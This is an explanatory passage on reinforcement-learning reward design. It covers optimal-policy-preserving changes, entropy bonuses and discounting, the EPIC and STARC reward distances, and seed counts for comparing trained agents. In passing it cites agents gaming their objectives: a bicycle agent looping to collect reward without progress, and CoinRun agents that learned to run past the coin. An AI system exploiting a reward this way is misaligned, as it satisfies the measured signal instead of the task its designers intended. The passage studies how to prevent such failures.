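These cases are relevant to a common rule that a change to a training signal is acceptable if it provably preserves the optimal policies. The rule is useful because a designer can apply it with algebra before training anything. It also keeps the stated task fixed and rules out loops in which an agent collects extra reward without making progress, as the bicycle agent did.

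An entropy bonus can make wandering forever worth more than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the entropy coefficient τ is 0.02. An agent that wanders forever, choosing at random between two actions, collects a total discounted bonus of 0.02 × 0.69/0.01 ≈ 1.4. This is more than the reward for reaching the goal, so a better optimiser would only find the wandering policy sooner.

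But the rule allows changes that can ruin a training run. Adding 1 to both rewards in the two-armed bandit kept the optimal policy but left most runs of the natural-gradient learner stuck on the worse arm. The rule also allows any auxiliary loss, since these losses don't change the reward. It rules out a smaller discount and an entropy bonus, both of which can improve the learned policy, and it would rule out the inaccurate reward models that trained a language model faster than accurate ones did.

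Much of the disagreement is about how close the learner will get to an optimum. With little data or a short run, the position of the optimum may matter less than how easily the learner can make progress. With more data, the bias accounts for more of the remaining error, which fits the finding that the best discount factor rises with the amount of data. A schedule can suit both stages. Amit and colleagues point to systems that raise the discount factor as learning progresses, and a programmer can likewise reduce an entropy bonus to zero. The final objective then has the original optimum, although the earlier objectives did not.

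### Reward distances

A yes-or-no rule also ignores how much a change costs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a graded measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its two steps. The first replaces each reward R(s,a,s') by

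R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are random states and actions from fixed distributions, the same one for S and S'. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the added terms cancel it exactly. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Shaping, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number all leave the distance at zero.

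For one-step tasks with three equally weighted actions, EPIC and the rule about the optimum can disagree:

| Old rewards | New rewards | Best action | EPIC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | same | 0.5 |
| 10, 9.99, 0 | 9.99, 10, 0 | different | 0.0009 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 11, 6, 1 | same | 0 |

The change in the second row moves the optimum, but the agent loses only 0.01 as a result. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits an optimal policy's regret, which is the reward lost by optimising one function instead of the other.

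STARC, a family of distances between reward functions that Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023, also gives bounds for policies that fall short of the optimum. If training improves a policy under the new reward, the loss under the old reward is at most the product of a constant, the STARC distance and the range of possible scores. The worst-case loss has a matching lower bound, so if the distance is large, some improvement under the new reward would cause a large loss under the old one, though training may never make that improvement.

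These measures have practical limits. EPIC needs rewards for most combinations of state, action and next state, many of which may be impossible. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Some STARC distances require value functions, which take much more computation.

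No reward distance of this kind measures how easily an agent learns. The distance is zero for the third row of the table, and for both helpful and unhelpful potentials on the same task. Relabelling and auxiliary losses leave the reward function unchanged, so comparing reward functions can't reveal their effects either.

### Comparing trained policies

To test the learned policy directly, one can train agents with and without a change and score both on the original reward and discount. The scores reflect the combined effects of exploration, approximation and early stopping. But this takes far more computation, and Nyanhongo and colleagues note that learning a policy can be unsafe in settings such as healthcare.

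Such a comparison can miss occasional failures if it uses too few runs. If a change makes one run in ten fail, the chance that every run succeeds is 73% with three random seeds, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. An experiment needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Comparing the agents' actions also helps, since agents with equal scores can behave differently.

A result from one dataset may not hold for another. In the Hopper experiment, someone who tested only the clean log would have rejected the smaller discount, and someone who tested only the log with 100 random fragments would have adopted it. The test environments matter just as much. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun would have looked successful on any number of seeds if every test level had the coin at the end.
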